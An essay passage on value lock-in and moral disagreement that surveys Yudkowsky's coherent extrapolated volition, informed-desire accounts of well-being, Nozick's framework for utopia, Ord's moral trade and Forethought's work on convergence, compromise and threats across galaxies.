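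Reversibility is the best protection against lock-in, provided that people still want to reverse the change when they should. An enhanced Agnes could keep the right to undo the operation for a century and never think of using it. A treatment that wore off after a year would be safer. She would then be back in something like her old state of mind when she decided whether to renew it, but would remember what she had thought and felt in the new one. In Paul's terms, she would have undone the personal transformation while keeping the knowledge. That may not always be possible, since Paul thinks the knowledge is often what changes the person, and a parent cannot return to being childless to think it over. If Agnes remembered a convincing argument against God's existence, her faith might not come back when the treatment wore off.

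The same choice between stability and revision arises for an AI that governs people's lives. An AI that preserved its goals, as Bostrom expects, would protect its makers' values from accidental loss, but it might impose them on descendants whose values had changed. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard argues that people would consider it a catastrophe if AI systems ran their world by their old values, and asks whether anyone today would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. He proposes an AI that redefines its goals at regular intervals, whether or not its current goals favour doing so. He also suggests that the people who count at each stage should decide by consensus who counts at the next, so that the AI would eventually serve new kinds of beings too.

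This is a small-steps test for a whole society, and it has the same weakness. Each generation might accept the next, even if the series led to something the first would have found appalling. Hibbard thinks badly outdated goals are the greater danger. He may be right if values improve as people learn, but an AI that kept adjusting to people's values would adjust just as readily to changes caused by propaganda.

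Lock-in could also happen without anybody choosing it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's language models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. OpenAI intends its specification to apply only zero to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its equivalent to change in important ways.

People can lose the means of revision in much the same way. If every Catholic in Agnes's town has the operation in the same year, soon nobody may want to go back, and there may be no believers left for them to compare themselves with. If a third of the Catholics decline, the town will still have a working parish ten years later, and anyone who regrets the operation will be able to return to it.

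## Coherent extrapolated volition: would people agree if they knew more?

People in a town where some keep to the old ways can still change their minds later, but a superintelligence with power over everyone's lives would need instructions before anyone had tried the alternatives. People's present wishes may also rest on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (usually shortened to CEV), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and only where they would then agree. The AI would follow people's reflective endorsement rather than what they say today.

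### From one person's wish to everyone's

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

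If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, it would be much harder to say what he would want from a superintelligence. He would need years of education to form a view, and by then he might have rejected many of his people's beliefs. But some of the wishes he has before that education are already relevant. For example, he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

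CEV would extend this to everyone alive, with no extra weight for the programmers. The AI would model people in enough detail to predict what they would want if four things were true of them:

1. They knew more, as Fred would if he had looked in both boxes.
2. They thought faster and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
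3. They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. The AI can tell from Fred's mind that he simply hates Steve, and that he also believes hatred never justifies killing. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, killing Steve is not part of his volition.
4. They had grown up further together. People form their views in company, so the AI would model them living and arguing with one another instead of reflecting alone.

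People would also have a say in which of their own desires the AI counted. Fred might ask it to ignore his temper.

The AI could not make all these predictions equally well, and Yudkowsky defines three quantities that should make it more cautious:

- *Spread* measures how unpredictable a volition is. If the best available model of you gives a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition has spread.
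- *Muddle* measures self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, and you would complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

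Yudkowsky thinks friends should extrapolate one another's wishes only a short distance, because humans predict one another badly and are too quick to interfere for other people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that. An AI could extrapolate further, but it should trust its predictions less as the distance grows.

### What counts as agreement

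Yudkowsky calls agreement between informed wishes *coherence*. It rises with the number of people who would want something and how strongly they would want it, and it falls as others object. Because strength counts, coherence differs from a majority vote. In his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula for weighing strength against numbers.

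The AI should mostly stay out of matters where people's informed wishes conflict. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, gives the example of people who all want to avoid being eaten by a paperclip-making AI but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from the paperclip maker and let them choose their own pizza. If it found nothing that humanity coherently wanted, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

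Blocking an action should also need less agreement than taking one, because a prohibition can rule out a small share of possible futures and leave people free to choose among the rest, while a positive plan steers everyone into a small share. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive today could understand. That chance would be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but a poor reason to fill their lives with cheesecake.

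The distinction is harder to apply to life extension. A ban on the injection prevents something, so it seems to need little agreement, but it also means that Tomas will age and die. For Yudkowsky, the agreement an action needs depends on how much of the future it closes off. A ban on all life extension should therefore need broad agreement, and a ban on one dangerous version of the drug should need much less.

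He preferred a few background rules that people could learn and rely on, much like laws of nature, to an AI that managed individual lives. His example of an existing rule is that people age, weaken and die, which he would like to reverse and Henry would like to keep.

Yudkowsky intended the procedure only as a first step. The AI would use it to work out what informed people would want next, which might be a constitution, a better procedure or no AI at all. This is why he starts with humanity as a whole instead of granting each person their own informed wish. A collective could decide to switch to individual wishes, but individuals who each controlled only their own share would have no way to change the rules they all live under.

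Coherent extrapolated volition could let a majority treat a minority badly. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of informed humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He does not want to prevent this by building in a list of rights, because he expects that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong. One safeguard he considers is a *Last Judge*, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and may answer only yes or no.

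Arbital suggests another check. The AI would work out what the project's contributors would want if they were better informed, and use this to approve or reject the result, but not to edit it. After a rejection, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. This protects contributors from an outcome they would find appalling, but it also gives them a veto that nobody else has.

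### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of the proposal within two days of writing it, and left the correction in the text. He feared that humanity might never escape a poor first version if changing the procedure required broad agreement. He now wanted the first version to include his rules about agreement only if they left that version easy to replace. He also warned that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

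Yudkowsky kept CEV as a goal, but a more distant one. Arbital presents it as a goal for a very advanced AI if the developers are extremely confident that they can give the AI a complicated goal, and as far too hard for a first attempt. Under this proposal, they should first build an AI for a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and might agree in advance to try CEV with their second AI. In a note he added in 2023, Yudkowsky doubted that humans of present intelligence should try CEV at all, however long they deliberated.

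CEV is then useful mainly as something that rivals could agree on in advance. Arbital compares the rivals to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one halfway between. But both might let the AI work out the mass from the evidence, especially before it had given an answer.

The rivals first have to agree on whose wishes to include. The proposal on Arbital would count everyone now alive equally, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, and would leave out animals and the dead. Informed people could still choose to protect animals. But if the developers included the informed wishes of animals and these turned out to be horrifying, it might be too late to remove them.

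A commenter on the page doubted that this was the obvious choice, since one could also weight people by their present influence or include everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would take away most of the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, which might give them a reason to oppose the project. CEV cannot settle this dispute about values, because the AI cannot begin until someone has chosen whose wishes it will study.

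### Informed selves in philosophy

Philosophers had already used a similar idea to define what is good for one person. Norlin (1995) describes *full information accounts*, on which a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these accounts to John Stuart Mill, who thought people fully acquainted with two options were the best judges of which was better. Later supporters include Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton.

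These accounts are appealing because they allow that people can be wrong about what is good for them. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. In another, a person who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good should prefer the desires people would have if they were informed to the ones they actually have. People check the battery in a watch because there is a correct time and the watch might be wrong. If the watch determined the time, there would be nothing to check. Enoch suspects that people who prefer informed desires are secretly assuming that there is a correct answer about what is good.

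Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream test. Testers cleanse people's palates between flavours so that people react to the ice cream and not to that morning's toothpaste. The test doesn't require assuming that one flavour is correct. This is a good answer for ice cream, because tasting it leaves people's preferences much as they were, but it is less convincing for Paul's vampires, because experiencing their life changes what a person wants from it.

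The philosopher Connie Rosati also objects that a person may have no reason to obey her informed self. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati thinks that full information accounts identify people with their current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are part of her motives. Agnes's wish to be a faithful Catholic would therefore go into the process from the start, but this helps her only if the wish is still there at the end.

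A reader of Arbital attributes to Sobel another objection, that a perfectly informed adviser might find an ordinary life so wretched compared with its own that it would recommend death. The reader would limit the adviser to knowledge and skills that the original person could gain with enough time. One could also ask what the informed Tomas would want for the unchanged Tomas, which would at least stop the adviser from judging everything by its own tastes.

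### Too many informed selves

There may be no single answer to what an informed Henry would want, because people's views can depend on the order in which they learn things. If Henry first meets a lonely man of 110, he may judge every later argument about long life differently than if he had first met a happy family of six generations. Suppose the AI models nine equally well-informed versions of him, who rank three lifespans as follows.

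| Versions of Henry | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Ordinary lifespan | 150 years | No limit |
| Three | No limit | 150 years | Ordinary lifespan |
| Two | 150 years | No limit | Ordinary lifespan |

If each version votes for its first choice, an ordinary lifespan wins with four votes. But 150 years wins if the AI compares the options in pairs, beating an ordinary lifespan by five to four and no limit by six to three. What the informed Henry wants therefore depends on the voting rule, which someone has to choose.

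That choice is circular if it relies on the informed selves, because the rule is supposed to sort them out. Choosing how to inform Henry raises the same problem. The actual Henry may choose badly because of the ignorance the process was meant to correct, and an improved Henry can choose only if the AI already knows what counts as an improvement. Asking him afterwards whether he approves of the method doesn't help, since a student drilled in a sect's doctrine will usually approve of the drilling.

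Yudkowsky saw this difficulty and proposed starting with a person's present idea of wisdom, taking one step towards it, then asking the slightly wiser person what wisdom is, while keeping track of the distance. This avoids circularity because each step depends only on the one before. But small differences at the start could lead to very different endpoints. Yudkowsky would be content with any of several endpoints as long as each was a good place to live.

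CEV also has less need than the philosophers' accounts to choose between the nine Henrys. Their disagreement counts as spread, which is a reason for the AI to leave the decision to Henry himself. Arbital makes a similar point about someone whose preferences for pizza toppings are circular: they prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A friend can still help by letting them choose the topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

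### The believer and the unbeliever

Which path the AI takes matters more to Agnes, since her faith might survive one and not another. Yudkowsky thought that even people with strong and opposed convictions could accept CEV. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence, afraid of getting it wrong, who ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he would refuse. They could instead advise him not to trust his present self, and to act on what all of humanity would want if it were wiser. They would expect this to lead the world to Islam, and he would expect it to lead somewhere else, but they could all agree to it.

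This is the same bargain as the one between the two scientists, and it depends on everyone trusting the method, which Agnes might not. Suppose she is 95% sure that God exists. She also thinks that faith comes through grace and prayer, so even if God exists, the people in an AI's model would have only a 30% chance of coming to know it. If God does not exist, she assumes they would stop believing. She should then put the chance that they end up as believers at only about 29%. She can be almost certain that God exists and still expect the people in the model to conclude otherwise, like a scientist who is sure of the electron's mass but thinks the AI's instruments are broken.

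Agnes could ask the AI to keep her love of God fixed and improve everything else, since CEV gives people some say in which of their desires count. Tomas would object that if she is mistaken about God, the AI would be acting on the kind of error the process was supposed to remove. Others could claim the same protection, including a man who wanted to keep his hatred of a neighbouring people.

Yudkowsky's idea of muddle gives one way to examine Agnes's request. He imagines a Fred who refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B, but who would be indignant to find box A empty. This Fred wants the diamond, so protecting his belief about the box doesn't help him. Similarly, if Agnes would feel cheated on learning that there was no God to meet, protecting her belief would not give her what she wants. But she might say that she would want to have lived as a Catholic even then, in which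 case her faith is more than a belief about whether God exists.

The AI would predict how people would change without having to convert the real Agnes, and Yudkowsky says that nobody is obliged to adopt the views it predicts. If the predicted Catholics lost their faith after learning more but still wanted real Catholics to worship in peace, Agnes could go on attending Mass all her life. She would get her wish for her own life, though perhaps not her wish that everyone else find God. The AI should also stop if it found that people did not want a machine without a soul to predict them, but this would protect believers only if enough other people shared the objection.

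A Last Judge could protect them more directly, by rejecting any future with empty churches. Yudkowsky sees a danger in letting people look at the future beforehand. If everyone was going to end up an atheist, he would rather the al-Qaeda programmers did not find out, because they might be tempted to meddle. He points out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The same veto that could save Agnes's faith would have let a judge in 1800 preserve the prejudices of that time.

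### Reasons to expect agreement, and to doubt it

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why informed wishes might cohere. Some people disagree because they have made different guesses about the facts, and others because they have reasoned badly or are acting on impulses they would disown. He also thinks that when two peoples hate each other, their wishes conflict and cancel out. Goodwill adds up, because Gandhi's love for everyone doesn't conflict with anyone else's.

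The conclusion of that last argument doesn't seem to follow, because people who love everyone can still disagree about what is good for them. Agnes wants Tomas to be saved, and Tomas wants her to stop worrying about being saved. Both mean well, but each would hate what the other wants for them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses one of Yudkowsky's arguments against the hope that human values would converge. Yudkowsky has long warned that an AI with almost human values could still create a worthless future, because small differences in goals become large when something very powerful pursues them to the limit. Nothing in the world corrects a goal the way events correct a false prediction. Carlsmith asks why this would not apply to differences between humans. Yudkowsky's examples of futures that would lose nearly all their value include one in which people repeat a single perfect experience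 forever and one in which they live in simulated worlds, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with either.

Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines share several stops, then split and end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules all agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they would build very different worlds if each could follow their theory to its conclusion. Carlsmith calls the expectation that reflection would bring people back into agreement "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended".

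Many people, given as much power as a paperclip-making AI, would probably do far better with it, and Carlsmith does not conclude that humans should regard one another as they would such an AI. If every small difference in values were disastrous, a person could not trust even their own future self after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to question how destructive small differences are, for AI as well as for humans.

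### Agreement on health and wealth

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sets a stricter test. It asks whether good conditions would produce "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Most people with power would have to reach the correct view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. They would also have to want what is best, whatever that turned out to be. Someone who helps the poor, but would keep doing so even after learning that something else was better, does not meet this condition.

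People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Agnes needs her health to go on pilgrimages, and Tomas needs his to go to music festivals. Forethought expects that once people have all the health and money they can use, they will turn to the purposes themselves, where they agree less.

The essay compares the theory that a good life consists of pleasure with the theory that it consists of getting what one wants. Followers of either theory would cure a painful disease. But with much better technology, followers of the pleasure theory might aim for uniform bliss in which people have hardly any desires left, which followers of the other theory might consider a very poor life.

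Some of today's agreement may also come from social pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People who no longer depended on others for trade or protection might have less reason to give in to such pressure.

Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, but this is little evidence of how close they will be after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. If they wander at random, the gap will tend to grow more slowly, with the square root of time. People have done so little moral reflection that they may still be in the first ten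 metres. Their views may also diverge faster in future if some people remain human while others upload their minds or take advice from different AI systems.

But the image leaves out anything that might draw the walkers together. Two people heading for the same mountain can end up in the same place even if they start far apart.

### Whether there is a moral truth to converge on

*Moral realists* think some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, and *anti-realists* deny it. Forethought argues that widespread moral convergence is unlikely in either case.

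If moral realism is true, people who reason well are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But if the truth is strange and unwelcome, they might not act on it. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to find out what is wrong, just as some would rather not hear about their duty to give to charity. If belief does not always motivate, people may accept that they have this duty and still not give.

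If anti-realism is true, only people's own attitudes could lead them to agree. Forethought imagines two people who both become utilitarians and want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on which experiences are the happiest, from a vast range that includes some no human has ever had. If the way they each reflect also depends on their personal preferences, they have even less reason to reach the same answer.

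Both parts of this argument depend on assumptions that an optimist could reject. The moral truth might be fairly close to ordinary kindness, in which case people would not find it hard to follow. The argument about the two utilitarians requires their values to match very closely. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so a slightly different idea of happiness can mean losing most of what matters. Most people are probably easier to please. Tomas could live happily in a world that a utilitarian thought was only a tenth as good as it could have been.

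The optimists are also right that much disagreement is factual, as the surveys about living to 120 suggested. Forethought accepts that advanced AI would probably remove many factual errors and reasoning mistakes that people recognise as soon as someone points them out. It quotes Bostrom's suggestion that humans make slow progress in philosophy because their brains are as badly suited to it as dogs are to walking on their hind legs. The pessimists are also guessing, because nobody has yet seen what better reasoners would agree on after thinking for much longer.

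Greater wealth might make people more willing to act on what they learned, because someone who already has everything they want for themselves may spend the next million on others. The evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

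People may also decline to follow their informed selves even when they trust those selves' reasoning. In Forethought's example, you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger who needed the money more. You may well buy the present anyway. Forethought suspects that most people today would see no point in this kind of reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves unpleasantly alien.

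CEV could work despite a good deal of disagreement, because it requires much less agreement than Forethought's test. People who would never agree on the best possible future could still agree that nobody should wipe them out, and probably that everyone should have access to cures for disease. The AI would leave most other choices open, which works for pizza toppings because one person's choice does not spoil another's.

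Letting each person decide works less well when one group's choice removes another's. Forethought compares this to a fork in the road, and it has more hope for trade between people who still disagree than for convergence. Suppose informed people all wanted cures but remained divided over ageing, so the AI let each person decide. Tomas could take the injection and Agnes could refuse it. Henry could refuse it too, but he would still lose the ordinary life he wanted once enough of his neighbours had taken it.

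## Dividing the future: can each group get most of what it wants?

Henry might keep his ordinary life if he could live somewhere else, among others who had refused the injection. If there is enough room and wealth for each group to live in its own way, people may not need to agree, even after long reflection.

### Many communities and a right to leave

The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed a version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) quotes his remark that the world he would most like to live in is not precisely the one you would choose.

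Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you can imagine, with any inhabitants you like, but they have the same power. Anyone who would prefer a different world can create it and go there, and you can abandon your own world once they have left. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009), a blog post, points out that leaving a world and creating one both take no effort or sacrifice. A world is stable when none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and would expect to last. A world in which everyone waited on you would not be stable, because the others would soon leave. Nozick compares a stable world to what economists call the core of an economy, an arrangement that no group of members could improve on for themselves by leaving together.

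Real people cannot create worlds, so Nozick proposes a framework in which they can create communities instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes it as a minimal state that keeps the peace between voluntary communities and protects each person's freedom to join or leave them. The communities can be as strict as their members like. Socialists could own everything in common, Tomas could live in a city where nobody aged, and Henry could live in a town where people still grew old.

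The framework also helps people find out what suits them. Nozick asks his readers to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, then asks whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. In 1978 he noted that about 6% of adult Israelis had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a commune with shared property, although the rest could have done so too. He took this as a sign that few people would choose socialism. The figure is fairly encouraging for Henry, since 6% of a country of ten million would be 600,000 people he could live among.

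Nozick distinguishes people by what they want for others. *Existential* utopians want their own kind of community and don't mind if others live differently. *Missionary* utopians hope to persuade everyone but will not force them. *Imperialistic* utopians would force everyone into one pattern. Agnes, who would like Tomas to find God, is probably a missionary. The 15 people in the earlier example who wanted nobody to have the injection are imperialistic if they would enforce that wish. Nozick's answer to them is that "you can't satisfy everyone".

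Nozick hoped to justify the framework without relying on his theory of individual rights, so it is awkward for him to exclude the imperialists just because they use force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could appeal to ignorance instead. Nobody knows which society is best, so forcing one on everyone would end the search too early. That is a good argument against most imperialists, but it won't persuade those who are certain they know which society is best.

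In practice, leaving a community can cost a person their job, home and family. *The Framework Is Libertarian but Any Community Within It Need Not Be* (2009) adds that real communities affect one another, so someone has to settle their disputes. Henry's town might share a river, a currency and a housing market with the city where nobody ages.

### How the Amish choose their technologies

The Amish are probably the best-known example of people who decide together which technologies to use. This Christian group of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, judges a device largely by how it would affect family and church life. Each congregation of a few dozen families has its own rules. Most forbid members to own cars, because cars would make it easier for families to scatter, but let them hire a neighbour to drive them. Many families keep the telephone in a shed, where it cannot interrupt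 dinner. A carpenter may run his saws on compressed air from a diesel engine, although his house is not connected to the electricity grid.

The Amish still depend on people who live differently. They buy steel, batteries and engines from outside, travel on public roads, go to ordinary hospitals and sell furniture to tourists. They are pacifists, so other people defend the country they live in. They also need legal exemptions, such as the one from Social Security that Congress gave self-employed Amish people in 1965.

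Henry's town would need much the same things from its neighbours, including medicines, defence and tolerance. Their prosperity might also make land harder for the town to afford. Land around some Amish settlements has become so expensive that many men who would once have farmed now work in factories or small businesses. Neighbours who lived for centuries and never sold their farms could make land even scarcer.

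### Trade between people with different morals

Separate communities are one way to live with disagreement. Another is moral trade, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *Moral Trade* (2015) as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He describes how people can sometimes exchange favours so that each thinks the world has improved.

In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he could give up meat without much trouble. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Neither has persuaded the other, but Victoria has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering, and Paul has directed several hundred dollars a year to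 people in poor countries.

People can trade even when they are on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which both support. The trade can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively. Rebecca would then think the two original gifts were worth a net $500 to her cause, and she should accept the trade as long as she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her own charity.

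People have occasionally organised markets for such trades. During the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched supporters of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in closely contested states with Democrats in safe ones. Each voted for the other's candidate, so the Democratic candidate got a vote where it might matter and Nader still got a vote towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. In 2012 another site planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of legal doubts.

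A trade has to leave each party better off by their own standards, so some things cannot be traded. Ord accepts that people cannot trade away what they regard as a strict duty. Agnes would not stop going to Mass in return for a donation to the poor, however large. She might stop campaigning against the clinic that offers the injection if Tomas helped her protect Catholic hospitals' right not to provide it, but only if she thought the injection was unwise rather than gravely wrong.

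### Why abundance might make sharing safer

Victoria and Paul are friends making a small bargain, but rival countries dividing the gains from a powerful technology might prefer to fight over them. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that countries would have less reason to fight if the gains were large enough. He has in mind AI that could automate almost any task and multiply humanity's resources a thousandfold.

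Suppose two countries start with equal resources. The table uses Drexler's growth rates to show what each would end up with, as a multiple of what it has now.

| Growth in total resources | Each country takes half | The greedy country takes 90% | The other country gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2.7 times | 0.3 times |
| Thousandfold | 1,000 times | 1,800 times | 200 times |

In the top row, the greedy country gains by leaving the other much poorer than before, but in the bottom row even the country with the small share becomes 200 times as rich.

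Drexler assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. A thousandfold gain is about 10 doublings and an 1,800-fold gain is about 10.8, so a country that tried to take 90% would risk 10 doublings to gain 0.8 more. It would do better to share if the attempt carried more than about an 8% chance of a war that wiped out its gains. With growth of only 50%, that threshold would be about 59%. War could also leave both countries worse off than they started, which makes greed less attractive in either case.

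On this assumption, the extra gain from greed is about 0.8 doublings in both rows. Abundance does not reduce this gain, but it gives the greedy country much more to lose. Drexler's later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, suggests that real people would be less greedy than the logarithm implies, because most would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million.

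The argument also works only if the countries foresee the whole gain and divide it in one decision. If they expected gains of only a few per cent a year and bargained again every year, they would always be closer to the top row. In 2018 Drexler thought that governments could not yet seriously discuss a thousandfold gain, and he wanted researchers to prepare agreements for when governments could.

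Some wishes do not become easier to satisfy as everyone gets richer. Drexler imagines billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft, which would end poverty without changing anyone's rank. That would disappoint anyone who wanted to rise, and Drexler admits that the wish for power over others remains a problem. In a footnote, he also sets aside the "deep disruptions of human affairs" that such technology would bring. Those disruptions are Henry's main objection, and having a spacecraft would not make up for them.

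### A bargain over a thousand galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, combines these ideas in its second half. They doubt that most people will ever agree on what makes the future good, but think a minority who care about this might get most of what they want through trade. They compare this minority to a millionaire who collects Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth but can acquire most of the coins because few other people want them as much.

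In the paper's main example, most people would be content with a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a smaller group believes the best future contains as much happiness as possible. If the majority got the Milky Way and the smaller group got all the other galaxies humanity could reach, each would have a future close to what it considers best.

An example with invented figures shows how much both groups could gain from trade. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and group A controls 900 of them. A scores 99 out of 100 as long as it has at least one galaxy. Group B controls the other 100 and scores one point for every ten galaxies it has. Without trade, A scores 99 and B scores 10. If A keeps one galaxy and gives B the other 899, A still scores 99 and B scores 99.9. B would need to offer only something small in return, perhaps help with whatever A lacks for its last point.

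But suppose B's people plan to live without ageing, and A thinks nobody should. A then loses 0.1 points for every galaxy B uses this way.

| | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A does not mind how B lives, no trade | 99 | 10 |
| A does not mind how B lives, trade | 99 | 99.9 |
| A objects, no trade | 89 | 10 |
| A objects, trade | About -1 | 99.9 |
| A objects, trade, and B agrees that its people will age | 99 | About 95 |

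A refuses the simple trade because its score would fall from 89 points to about -1. Smaller trades would also lower A's score, by 0.1 points for each galaxy traded. A now has a preference about others, so it values keeping its unused galaxies empty. Ronald Dworkin thought a society should ignore such preferences when making laws, but A owns the galaxies and can refuse to sell them for any reason.

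The bottom row shows that the groups can sometimes still reach a deal. If ageing would lower B's score by only 5%, B can accept it as a condition of the sale, and both groups do much better than they would without a deal. This depends on what A objects to, because B has nothing to concede if living without ageing is its whole purpose.

It is hard to say how often such objections would prevent agreement. In a Pew survey, most Americans said that anyone who wanted life-extending treatments should be able to get them, which suggests that many people who would refuse a technology could accept its use elsewhere. Henry would probably stop minding how Tomas lived if Tomas were in another galaxy, because Henry's complaint is about his own town. But distance makes no difference to a person who thinks a practice has victims. Someone who believes that an embryo is a person, or that farm animals suffer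 terribly, will believe the same about embryos and animals in another galaxy.

### When both groups want everything

The trade between A and B works because A is easily satisfied. If two groups each control 500 galaxies and both score in proportion to the number they have, each scores 50, and any galaxy that changes hands helps one as much as it hurts the other. Drexler's argument is also weaker for such groups. If a group values 1,800 times its present wealth almost twice as much as 1,000 times, trying to grab 90% is worthwhile unless the risk of losing everything it would have gained exceeds about 44%.

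Forethought describes two ways such groups might still gain. First, they may want different resources. One may care more about nearby galaxies and the other about distant ones, or one may want wealth now and the other later. Second, they might find a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that serves both. If one group wants blissful lives and the other wants wise ones, they could create people who are both. If each group considered these lives 80% as good as its own ideal, each would get 80% of what it wants, instead of the 50% it would get from an even split.

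Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrids would help much when each group has a very specific idea of the best use of a galaxy. Similar groups may even have the least to trade. They imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship is the most important thing in life but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie could probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob, because Annie and Bob both believe nobody can worship two gods at once.

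Few people today want as much as possible of anything on a cosmic scale. Forethought guesses that altruists would be roughly ten times as common among those who do as in the population as a whole. Even so, if one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the right kind, such altruists would make up only one in 100 of the people who always wanted more. The others might want monuments to themselves or more galaxies than their rivals, and their number could grow once people had every comfort.

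### Threats

Threats, like trade, let people profit from one another's concerns. In Forethought's example, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he loses resources to a cause he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he probably thinks the world would be better if Alice did not exist.

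If group A objected to what happened in B's galaxies, B could extort concessions from A by threatening to fill its 100 galaxies with the things A hates most. This threat would not work on a group that cared only about its own galaxy.

Carrying out even a few threats could undo most of the benefit of trade. Suppose people devote 1% of all resources to making things as bad as possible for somebody. If bad outcomes count as much as equally large good ones, the value of the future falls from 100 to 98, because that 1% does one unit of harm instead of one unit of good. If bad outcomes count 100 times as much, the value falls to 99 minus 100, or -1, which is worse than nothing.

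Laws against threats may not be enough. Most countries already punish blackmail and extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that existing law covers only some harmful threats and that the rest may be very hard to define objectively. They are also unsure that every group would accept a broader law or that it would last. A group could remove the reason to threaten it by announcing that it will never give in, but only if others believe the announcement. People with good values may be at a particular disadvantage because they are less willing to make threats themselves.

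Forethought therefore thinks the success of trade depends heavily on threats. If people carry out some threats, trade probably works only for moral views that a limited amount of good can satisfy and that do not give bad outcomes much extra weight. If society can prevent threats, trade should fail mainly for views that no limited amount of good can satisfy. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices.

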